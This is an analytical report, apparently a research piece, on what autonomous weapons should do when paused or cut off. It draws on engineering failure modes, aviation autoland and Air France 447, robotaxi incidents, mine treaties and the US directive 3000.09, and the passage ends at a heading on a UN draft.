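# What a paused autonomous force keeps doing: fail-safe, fail-operational and defense-preserving defaults

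## What it means to pause an autonomous force

Pausing a military force means suspending some or all of its weapon functions while keeping open the possibility of resuming them. Armies have long done this with ceasefires and orders to hold fire, and people who receive such orders use their own judgment about what the orders leave out. A sentry told to cease fire, for example, still takes cover. An autonomous weapon can only follow its software, so someone has to decide in advance what it does when it receives a pause order or loses radio contact and gets no further instructions. Engineers can program it to shut down, hold its position, return to base, keep defending itself or strike back when hit. The behavior they choose is the weapon's default state.

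The choice matters more as forces come to depend on such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US officials want a new four-star headquarters for uncrewed forces to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, though setting it up still requires legislation. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes US Navy plans for uncrewed vessels that would scout contested waters and, if war broke out, fire missiles at ships and land targets. Russia and China are building similar uncrewed systems.

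### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments, campaigners and arms makers use the phrase "autonomous weapon" differently, which is the complaint behind Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its standing directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an "autonomous weapon system" as any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

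Selecting a target means identifying the particular thing or group of things to attack, and engaging it means using force on it. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked out is therefore only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A ship's gun that finds an incoming missile and fires at it is autonomous, even if a sailor sits beside it ready to switch it off. The department calls a weapon supervised in this way an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

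The directive's wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the drafters dropped "human" before "operator", but they also defined an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. The wording may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new text was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper report that relays the Washington Post.

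Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on what its owners permit. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Without that rule, the same drone would fall into a different category. Pausing a weapon likewise changes what its software is allowed to do, and may not affect the hardware at all. The software can also run outside the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition should cover programs that assign targets to hundreds or thousands of drones at once. If they are right that decisions are moving to such programs, a single pause command could stop a whole fleet, but the fleet could keep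 running if that command failed.

Defensive systems have run automatically for longest, and they are also the part of a force that crews would least like to switch off. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, notes in a 2026 paper that the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries have for decades been able to select and fire on targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Offensive examples are fewer and more disputed. Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U attack drone can find and strike targets unaided, but Bondar and Mande hold that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest.

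### Escalation at machine speed

The case for a pause starts with the worry that autonomous forces could escalate faster than people can follow. Suppose two forces are within range of each other, and each has software that monitors the other and proposes or takes the next step. One side's drone turns toward the other's ships, and the ships' fire-control radar locks on to it. The first side's software classifies the lock as preparation to shoot and moves its launchers to readiness, which the other side's sensors detect. No step is absurd by itself, but the whole sequence can run before an officer finishes reading the first alert.

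The fullest statement of this worry is *Preventing a flash war*, an undated essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law and written by an infantry officer, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics. It compares the situation to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had done so. For the same reason, software with the goal of winning the battle may find that escalation is the best next move, and win a skirmish but start a war.

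They don't expect human supervision to fix this. When machines on both sides are reacting to each other, people are too slow to follow. If a person must approve the response, time pressure pushes them toward approving whatever the machine proposes. In their example, a commander receives a warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border. The commander gets a list of options and a few minutes, which is not enough time to check whether the tanks are real.

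Nobody has observed a flash war, so the argument rests on reasoning and analogy. But even the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged faster military adoption of AI, warned in 2021 that unchecked use "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability" (quoted in Klare). There is nonetheless pressure to reduce human involvement. According to revised US targeting doctrine quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

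Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems from even this short delay, because a gun held for five seconds may lose its chance to fire.

### The circuit breaker

*Preventing a flash war*, two of whose three authors had worked in finance, takes its other remedy from the stock market. It reports that in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 9 percent in five minutes, with losses of about $1 trillion. A large sale of futures on the S&P 500 share index set off high-frequency trading algorithms, which passed the falling contracts back and forth. Human investors then sold too, which deepened the fall. The essay cites US regulators for the view that the algorithms were the main drivers, but concedes that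 the definitive cause has not been established. The episode illustrates how a loop between machines can escalate out of control, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

After the Black Monday crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when a major share index moves too fast. The 2010 crash showed that halts based only on the whole index were not enough, and equity markets added breakers for single stocks.

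The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay applies the idea to war. States would agree on an "escalation metric" that rises with the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require them to build a breaker tied to this metric into every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. If the metric rose too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance and reconnaissance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

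The paper identifies two difficulties. An exchange controls its own circuit breaker, but no equivalent authority controls a battlefield. An aggressor might also take what it wants in steps small enough to stay under the threshold. For the second problem, the paper suggests subtler metrics and allowing the defender some proportionate response. Under its proposal, defenders may still suffer short-term defeats so that a wider war can be avoided, which they might not accept.

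Another difference seems more basic: a trading halt stops everyone at once, and shares are in no physical danger while it lasts, but a military circuit breaker doesn't stop a missile already in the air. That may be why the military version was a partial pause from the start, with offense off and the sensors on.

### Two groups of ships in a strait

In an invented example, two rival naval groups, North and South, face each other in a strait. Each group has ten crewed ships, uncrewed strike boats carrying antiship missiles, and drones that scout and jam. Every ship has automatic point defense, meaning short-range weapons that shoot down anything coming at that ship. The groups are 30 kilometers apart and the missiles fly at 300 meters a second, so a missile takes 100 seconds to cross.

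A North drone strays too close to a South ship, whose point defense shoots it down. North's software classifies this as an attack, and a North strike boat fires two missiles. A pause begins within the next 100 seconds, in one of four possible ways.

If the admiral of one navy, North, orders its autonomous force to pause, the order has to reach every boat and drone over a data link. A boat whose link is blocked by a headland keeps operating until the order gets through. The admiral of the opposing navy, South, doesn't receive the order, and from across the water a paused group may look much like one that is reloading.

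The two sides could agree to a pause. Both would then know that it is in effect and could compare what they see with the terms, which specify which functions stop, when, and for how long. But they cannot negotiate an agreement in 100 seconds, so they have to reach one before the crisis or wait until the first exchange of fire is over.

An automatic trigger, or circuit breaker, could start the pause, and it can act fast enough. But somebody chose its threshold months earlier, without knowing the specific situation in which it would be applied. A faulty sensor might trip the breaker for no reason, and an opponent who has learned the threshold might trip it on purpose when a pause would help them.

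A fault or a lost link could also pause a force without anyone deciding to. The Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of "failure" alongside malfunctions and coding errors, so an enemy can impose this kind of pause. What a system does next depends on its design. Bondar and Mande write that most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the control link. Others continue their mission. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the target groups, but according to Just Security each drone could correct its path and detonate on impact after losing its pilot's signal. Americans for Responsible Innovation call the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also note that nobody can call the weapon back in that situation.

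An ordered pause can turn into a lost-link pause for part of the force. If North's admiral orders a halt while South is jamming communications, the boats that receive the order obey it, and the rest switch to whatever behavior their designers chose for a lost link.

### What is running when the pause begins

Suppose an automatic trigger trips on both sides 40 seconds after the launch, when the missiles have 60 seconds left to fly. Each group then has everything listed below in operation, except that only North has missiles in the air.

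| Running at that moment | What it does | What follows if it stops at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar, cameras and sonar detect ships, aircraft and missiles | The group cannot see what is coming |
| Target tracks | Software keeps an estimate of where each contact is, where it is heading and whether it is hostile | The estimates go stale, and the group has to rebuild them before it can act |
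| Data links | Carry tracks and orders between ships, boats and drones | Boats and drones cannot hear a recall, or an order to resume |
| Launchers | Hold missiles ready to fire | No new missiles leave |
| Weapons in flight | Fly toward their targets | A missile has no way to wait: it accepts a command to turn away or destroy itself, or it flies on |
| Electronic attack | Jams the other side's radar and radio | The other side can see and talk again |
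| Point defense | Shoots down missiles close to the ship | Missiles already in the air meet no resistance |

The launchers are the only part of the force that is easy to pause, because halting them prevents new missile launches and leaves the ships as well protected as before. Most of the other functions are linked. Point defense needs sensors and tracks, so a group that keeps its guns working must also keep its radar on, and the same radar picture can be used to aim the strike boats. If South continues its electronic attack during the pause, the jamming may block the order that would stop North's boats.

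### The dilemma

If South's admiral stopped everything, two missiles would reach undefended ships a minute later. An opponent who knew that South's whole force shuts down whenever the breaker trips would also have a reason to fire just before it tripped.

Suppose South stops its strike boats but keeps its radars and point defense running. It may well survive the missiles. But North's admiral, 30 kilometers away across the water, sees radars still transmitting and guns still turning to track objects, and can't see that the strike boats have lost their permission to fire. South would also want working defenses if it were about to attack, because it would have less to fear if it expected to shoot down the missiles North fired back. North may conclude that South hasn't paused anything important, and keep its own boats ready.

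So stopping everything leaves a paused force exposed, but keeping its defenses on may not reassure anyone. Both admirals face this problem at the same time, and each has to guess which defaults the other side's engineers chose long before the ships sailed. How much reassurance a pause must give to calm a crisis is a separate question.

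## What fail-safe, fail-passive and fail-operational mean in engineering

Engineers were choosing default states long before anyone automated a weapon. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. That default is easy to choose because a stopped train is usually out of danger. An airliner seconds from touchdown in fog can't stop, so its designers had to choose a different default for when a part breaks. Engineers' terms for these defaults also apply to weapons, although different branches of engineering define them differently.

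### Faults, failures and halts

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and two other computer scientists, separately defines fault, error and failure, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as ice blocking the tube that measures an aircraft's airspeed. An error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state, such as a false airspeed in the computer's memory. A failure occurs only when the service the system delivers goes wrong, for example when the autopilot flies too slowly. If the computer detects the false airspeed and discards it, there has been a fault and an error but no failure.

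They also distinguish a shutdown, in which someone with authority halts the system on purpose, from an outage, which follows a failure. In the strait, a boat that obeys North's pause order is shutting down, while one that stops because jamming has cut its link is in an outage. The designer can plan a shutdown as an orderly sequence, but an outage starts whenever the fault occurs, perhaps halfway through an engagement.

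A fail-stop system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all halts, after which it produces no further wrong output. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of the working service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is larger than that benefit by orders of magnitude. Only the definition of fail-safe depends on how much harm a failure does. The air brake is both fail-stop and fail-safe. A heart pacemaker that reliably stops when it breaks would be fail-stop but not fail-safe, because stopping could kill the patient.

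"Fail-passive" has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system whose output freezes when it fails. In aviation, it means a system whose failure causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude, as defined in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in May 2026. An autopilot that froze with the nose pitching down would meet the first definition but not the second, and would be dangerous. The rest of this report uses the aviation meaning, in which the system disconnects without a dangerous disturbance and a human takes over.

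The FAA defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete "the specified phases of an operation" after any single component fails, once the aircraft has passed a designated point. This definition is narrower than the name suggests, since it covers one failure and only part of a flight. Avižienis and colleagues mention the term only as shorthand in aerospace specifications. For example, a requirement written FO/FO/FS means that the system keeps working after the first and second faults and reaches a safe state after the third. The opposite of all these designs is fail-deadly, in which a failure or an attack triggers the use of force.

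### Landing in fog

In the worst visibility, which regulators call Category III, pilots may not see the runway until they are less than 100 feet above it. Many approaches have a decision height, at which a pilot who can't see enough must abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around).

Suppose a fault develops at 80 feet in an aircraft with a fail-passive landing system. A monitor detects the fault, the autopilot disconnects and a warning sounds. The system has kept the aircraft in trim, so the aircraft stays on roughly the same path for the moment. The pilot, who has been watching the approach, needs only seconds to take over and either lands by hand or goes around. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2022), allows such a system to lose automatic landing below the decision height no more than once in a thousand approaches. It also requires the system to detect and neutralize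 all but extremely remote faults before they significantly affect the flight path.

A fail-operational aircraft has an alert height instead. *CATEGORY II AND III ILS*, a chapter on landing by radio beam in a US Air Force flight manual, puts it at 100 feet. If one of the redundant channels fails above that height, at 600 feet for example, the others could still land the aircraft, but they would have less protection against a second fault. The system alerts the crew, who break off the approach. If the same channel fails below the alert height, at 80 feet for example, the remaining channels complete the landing. Under the FAA criteria, the aircraft must still touch down between 200 and 3,000 feet past the start of the runway, with its outer wheels within 70 feet of the centerline.

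The criteria also require the system to suppress any alert about dropping from fail-operational to fail-passive once the aircraft is below the alert height. The FAA gives no reason in that passage, but a plausible one is that a pilot who saw the alert would be tempted to go around when continuing the landing is safer.

The logic behind the alert height fits in one line. Let *q* be the chance of a further failure before touchdown, *C* the harm if that failure causes a crash, and *A* the expected harm from going around at the present height. Continuing is better when

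*q* × *C* < *A*

As the aircraft descends, *q* shrinks because less time remains for anything else to break. *A* grows, because a go-around from very low altitude can bring the wheels into contact with the runway. The alert height belongs where the two sides are equal. (The regulators don't write it this way, but their definition ties the height to the characteristics of the aircraft and its landing system, which determine these quantities.)

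Passing the alert height changes the default response to a single fault, but a person can still overrule that default and abandon the landing. The FAA requires that the aircraft be able to go around safely from any point down to touchdown, and that the pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot at any time.

### What the spare channels buy

An autopilot channel is a chain of sensors and computers that can steer the aircraft. If a system has only two channels and they disagree, a comparator can show that one is wrong but not which one. The sound response is to disconnect, which makes the system fail-passive. To finish a landing after a failure, the system also has to identify the bad channel. With three channels, two can outvote the third. Another arrangement uses two self-checking pairs. If the halves of one pair disagree, that pair disconnects and the other keeps steering the aircraft.

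Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the last 200 feet take 20 seconds. The chance *p* that a given channel fails in that time is about 1 in 1.8 million. A two-channel system disconnects if either channel fails, or about once in 900,000 landings. A three-channel system loses the ability to land only if two channels fail within the same 20 seconds, which has a probability of about 3*p*², or once in a trillion landings.

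That last figure is far too good, because it assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1 percent of channel failures hit all three at once, the system would fail from that cause once in 180 million landings, or about 6,000 times as often as from two separate failures. Avižienis and colleagues call these common-mode failures. They note that identical channels can protect against worn-out hardware, because parts wear out independently, but not against many design mistakes, which are present in every copy. Three copies of one target-recognition program, for example, would probably all mistake the same fishing boat for a warship. Protecting against such mistakes requires channels designed separately by different people.

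If designers make very pessimistic assumptions about faults, they need more redundancy and more complicated machinery to manage it, which can make the whole system less dependable.

The FAA warns that two fail-passive systems don't necessarily make a fail-operational one. A manufacturer may combine a fail-passive autopilot with a fail-passive head-up display, which projects guidance in the pilot's line of sight, but has to show that the combination meets the broader standard. The autopilot must be the primary means of control and the head-up display the backup. In this design the pilot is one of the redundant channels, and the landing depends on the pilot being ready to take over at the right moment.

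### Losing functions in steps

Many systems do several things at once and can lose some of them without losing all. Engineers call an orderly loss of this kind graceful degradation. Airbus airliners are the best-known example. On an Airbus A330 the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to one of three sets of rules:

- In normal law, the computers hold the aircraft within limits. A pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will still keep the wing from stalling, which is when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.
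- In alternate law, the aircraft responds to the stick in much the same way in pitch, but some of the limits are gone, and a pilot can stall it.
- In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, without those protections, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand.

Each step down removes functions that need information or equipment the aircraft no longer has. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the computers can't enforce limits that depend on it, and enforcing them with false data could be worse than dropping them.

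On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's three speed probes. The same ice affected all three, so this was a common-mode failure. The autopilot disconnected and the controls went from normal to alternate law, which was a correct step down in engineering terms.

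The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. Normal law would have prevented this stall. The other pilot had begun reading out the message about alternate law and its protections. But according to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

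Two details of the descent matter for any machine that degrades in steps. The airspeed readings were bad for only about a minute, but the controls stayed in alternate law until the end because recovering the data didn't restore the lost functions. The stall warning also went silent when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers reject measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow as unreliable at such speeds. That rule was reasonable by itself, but it meant the warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, making the correct response to a stall seem like a mistake.

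The BEA's account of the crash also covers training, surprise and how the two pilots worked together, so the control laws alone don't explain it. But within a second or so, the same stick movement had become more dangerous, and the only signs were one message among several and some changed symbols. For landing systems, the FAA asks for a "positive, continuous, and unambiguous indication" of the modes in operation. A naval crew would need an indication at least as clear if its weapons switched to a reduced mode during a pause.

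### When stopping or pulling over does harm

A train and an office computer both have an obvious safe state, but two incidents in San Francisco suggest that a car does not.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over toward the curb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and their reports came out in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its default after a side impact was to move out of the lane.

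Pulling over is a sensible default after most minor collisions, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Here it was worse than staying put. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so they would stay put in similar cases. Whether stopping or pulling over is safer depends on facts about the scene, and the car had one of those facts wrong.

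Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

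One car waiting at a junction for a human answer is a minor failure in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. When many cars do this during a blackout, the harm is far greater and falls on other drivers. The designers had judged the default one car at a time, but the outage triggered it in many cars together. A military circuit breaker would trigger its default in many weapons at once by design. If each paused weapon asked a person what to do next, hundreds of requests would arrive within the same few seconds, when the people answering had the least time to think.

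### Safe for whom, and against what

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences "on the user(s) and the environment." For most machines, the interests of users and of the people around them are roughly the same. An airliner's passengers and the people living under its flight path both want it to land normally. A weapon is built to harm someone, so these interests differ, and at least three groups have a stake in what it does when it halts. The table applies this to the two naval groups in the strait, from South's point of view.

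| Default during a pause | South's own crew | A fishing boat nearby | North's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point defense shuts off | An incoming missile meets no resistance | The gun can't hit the boat by mistake | Aircraft and drones can pass close to South's ships |
| Point defense stays on | The gun can still stop a missile | Stray shells or a wrong identification could sink the boat | A drone that strays too close may be shot down |
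| Strike boats stop where they are | The boats are exposed to attack or capture | Armed, uncrewed hulls drift in the shipping lane | The boats launch nothing while they stay halted |
| Strike boats return to base | The group loses firepower but keeps the boats | The lane clears | Armed boats are moving, perhaps without a clear purpose |

No row is best for everyone. If the specification of a ship's gun includes "on failure, go to the safe state", it must also define whom that state protects and from what danger. Shutting the gun down protects a fishing boat that has been misidentified as a threat, but not the ship's crew if a missile is in the air. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability, a system's readiness to do its job, can conflict with safety. In a defensive weapon, availability is also a kind of safety for the people it defends.

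Every dangerous machine involves such trade-offs, and engineers settle them anyway. Cruise and Waymo both settled theirs by changing the software. They could do so because regulators, passengers and the companies broadly agree on which outcomes are bad. Two navies have no such agreement. South's engineers work for South, and they will tend to value the lives of South's sailors more than North would like.

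The kind of task also limits which defaults are possible. A strike boat can be fail-passive. If its autonomy shuts off before launch, it holds its fire and waits for an officer, and an hour's delay may not lead to any deaths. Point defense against a fast missile can't be fail-passive because there is too little time for a person to take over. If the gun reaches 2 kilometers and the missile flies at 300 meters a second, the engagement lasts under seven seconds. When an autopilot disconnects, the aircraft stays on a steady path while the pilot takes over, but a missile keeps closing while a sailor takes over the gun. A force that wants protection through a fault or a pause therefore needs fail-operational point defense, with the spare channels this requires.

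A paused defensive system must stay fail-operational for longer than a landing airliner. The airliner's landing system is exposed only during the descent from 200 feet, and the crew can check the equipment beforehand. If the invented three-channel system, with each channel failing once in 10,000 hours, runs without repair through a 24-hour pause, the chance that at least two channels fail independently rises from about one in a trillion to about one in 58,000. That risk may still be acceptable, but the figure excludes battle damage and jamming, which are deliberate and may affect every channel at once. A defensive system that is fail-operational for an engagement may not remain so through a pause of unknown length.

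### Where a weapon has its alert height

During an automatic landing, an airliner's default is to break off the approach if a fault occurs above the alert height, but to carry on if the same fault occurs below it. A weapon that is paused in the middle of a task also needs a default for whether to break off or carry on, and the answer differs sharply between defense and attack.

Suppose South's gun is firing at a missile 1,500 meters away, five seconds from the ship, when the breaker trips. If the target really is a missile, ceasing fire would save a few shells but might get the crew killed, so for them the gun is well past its alert height. If the target might be a civilian aircraft, continuing to fire could kill the people aboard, and ceasing fire could be right even in the last second. Everyone knows what an airliner is meant to do and agrees that it should succeed, but the gun's alert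 height depends on how reliably the crew and their software have identified the target.

North's two missiles, flying the other way, are harder to classify. The sailors on South's ships would want the missiles to turn away at any distance, so for them there is no alert height. The people on the fishing boat would prefer an early turn, since a missile that destroys itself overhead may drop burning wreckage on them. Aborting loses North two missiles, which is a small loss while neither has hit. Once the first has struck, North's admiral may reason that the war has begun and that calling off the second leaves South better able to shoot back. If the admiral expects to reason this way, North may ask its engineers to treat launch as the point past which weapons carry on. The pause would then not stop missiles already in flight, even though they were what made it urgent.

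The hardware can also set the point of no return. A reusable drone has to turn back while it still has enough fuel to get home. An expendable attack drone may have no way to land, so it can only strike or crash somewhere else, and a designer who wants it to abort has to choose the crash site in advance. A missile with no data link and no preset rule for aborting passes the point of no return at launch.

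Aviation regulators set a height below which an aircraft may continue landing by default after a single fault, and require that a human can still break off the landing below it. The second rule is harder to copy for autonomous weapons, because the human needs a working link to the weapon, and that link may be jammed.

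## What law and policy require of a halted weapon

Governments first agreed on what a weapon should do once nobody controls it in Hague Convention VIII of 1907. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies had laid mines off northern China, and some broke loose and went on sinking merchant and fishing boats after the war. Under the convention, a contact mine laid to drift must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target.

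An anchored mine may remain live while it stays in place. The parties promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless after a limited time. A weapon guarding a fixed place can therefore keep working, but it has to become harmless if it drifts. Governments could accept this because a drifting mine is of little use to the navy that laid it and may sink that navy's own ships. The one-hour limit would work poorly for a strike boat, which at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometers in an hour, almost twice the distance between North and South.

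The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, sets more exact limits in its 1996 Amended Protocol II, which covers landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of scattered antipersonnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it by using up an essential part, such as the battery. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine.

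If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, but only 10 may still be live after four months. At those limits, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the self-destruct mechanism fails to destroy. Scattered antivehicle mines need similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no figures for them.

For mines like these, becoming harmless is a safe default for nearly everyone, because an old mine endangers passers-by and has usually lost most of its military value. The point defense on South's ships is different because the crew may need it most when a pause begins.

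### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's standing policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover mines. The directive binds only the department, but it contains some of the most detailed public rules on what an autonomous weapon should do when something goes wrong. Several of its rules relevant to a halt changed between *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and the January 2023 version.

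| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended | It terminates the engagement or seeks a human operator's input before continuing; the stated limit is time | It terminates the engagement or obtains an operator's input before continuing; the limits include time, area and other constraints |
| Communications fail | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage new targets by itself | No equivalent rule |
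| Supervised defenses exempt from senior review | Local defense of crewed bases and platforms, without selecting people as targets | Local defense of crewed bases and platforms, including over a network, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
| Operators switch functions on and off | They need clear procedures | They need clear procedures, and an interface that clearly shows which actions the system will perform |

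The rule about terminating an engagement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Suppose North sends a strike boat to attack a certain type of ship inside a marked area, and the only such ship sails out of the area. Under the 2023 text, the boat has to give up the attack or obtain an operator's input before continuing. The 2012 text used "seek" instead of "obtain", which could have let the boat ask and then continue without an answer, though the drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. If South is jamming the link, the boat can't get the operator's input, so under the 2023 text it has to break off the attack.

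This rule applies when the weapon can't finish within the limits its commander intended, so a pause order doesn't directly trigger it. A pause arguably changes what the commander intends, but a missile in flight without a data link can't receive the change, so only limits set before launch can stop it.

### When the link fails

The lost-communications rule of 2012 barred a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link from attacking targets its operator had not already chosen, but left its other behavior to the designer. The drone could go home, circle, crash or fly on to a target already chosen. The Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb would probably have complied, because they could complete their attacks on target groups picked by operators.

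Dropping the rule in 2023 may have changed less than it appears. A boat that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Officials could also have approved such a boat under the 2012 directive by reviewing it as an autonomous weapon. But the 2012 directive stated a plain default for engineers to design to, which they now have to infer from the definitions and the approval process.

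Both versions exempt some defensive weapons from the senior review. An automatic gun supervised by an operator is exempt if it protects a crewed ship or base against attacks that are urgent or arrive in overwhelming numbers. In 2012 the exemption for ships covered only weapons on board the ship they defended. Since 2023 the weapon may be elsewhere on a network, so weapons on one ship can automatically defend another. The 2023 version also adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, such as the strike boats.

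These exemptions only shorten an approval process. They require a gun neither to keep working during a pause nor to stop. They also depend on supervision by an operator who can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and an operator can't do that if jamming cuts the link to an uncrewed boat.

The designers of that boat can make its gun stop firing when the link fails, but then an enemy could disarm the boat by jamming the link. Or they can let the gun keep firing without supervision, in which case it's hard to see how it still fits the exemption. The directive doesn't specify which they should choose.

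### Switching off part of a weapon

A partial pause fits the directive's wording, which requires procedures for operators to activate and deactivate "system functions". A navy could therefore switch off launchers and leave radars running. The 2023 requirement to show which actions the system will perform would help the crew during such a pause.

Both versions also have rules for testing a weapon's operating states, which would include a paused mode. If a navy adds this mode after the weapon's initial operational testing, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves while paused. They may also have to retest the whole system if the change affects how the weapon moves between states, including how it regains its permissions.

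The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The definition expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets," so the department does not treat holding fire as automatically safe. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it wants availability as well as safety, and it leaves the balance to the people who design and approve each weapon.

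### The overdue update

The 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, set a September 3 deadline for updating it, but no update had appeared publicly by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued new rules without releasing them. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the relevant policy may never become public.

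The memorandum contains few details about what the update should include. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for an annual review of the directive. The update must also fit a general policy that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Shutting a weapon down and switching off only its strike functions are both corrective actions, and the definition sets no preference between them.

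On who may disable a military AI system, the memorandum is more specific. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability to:

- prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend,
- disable or degrade it, or
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The original is a single sentence, and it's unclear whether approval matters only for modifications or for all of these acts. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, supports the broader reading, in which a company could also disable a system with prior approval.

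As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations) that many observers see this requirement as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

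None of this prevents a US commander from pausing US weapons, but it does limit who else can pause them. The restriction protects a ship's crew, because a supplier that could remotely shut down the ship's point-defense software could leave them undefended during an attack.

Read literally, though, the same restriction could rule out a circuit breaker shared with an opponent. Under the treaty proposed in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay, an opponent could raise the escalation metric by its own actions, and so would have a capability to prevent the use of American systems. If approval covers every kind of interference, as the fact sheet suggests, the US government could give that approval by joining the treaty. On the narrower reading, the treaty would conflict with the memorandum, and a president would have to change the policy to join.

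### The United Nations draft

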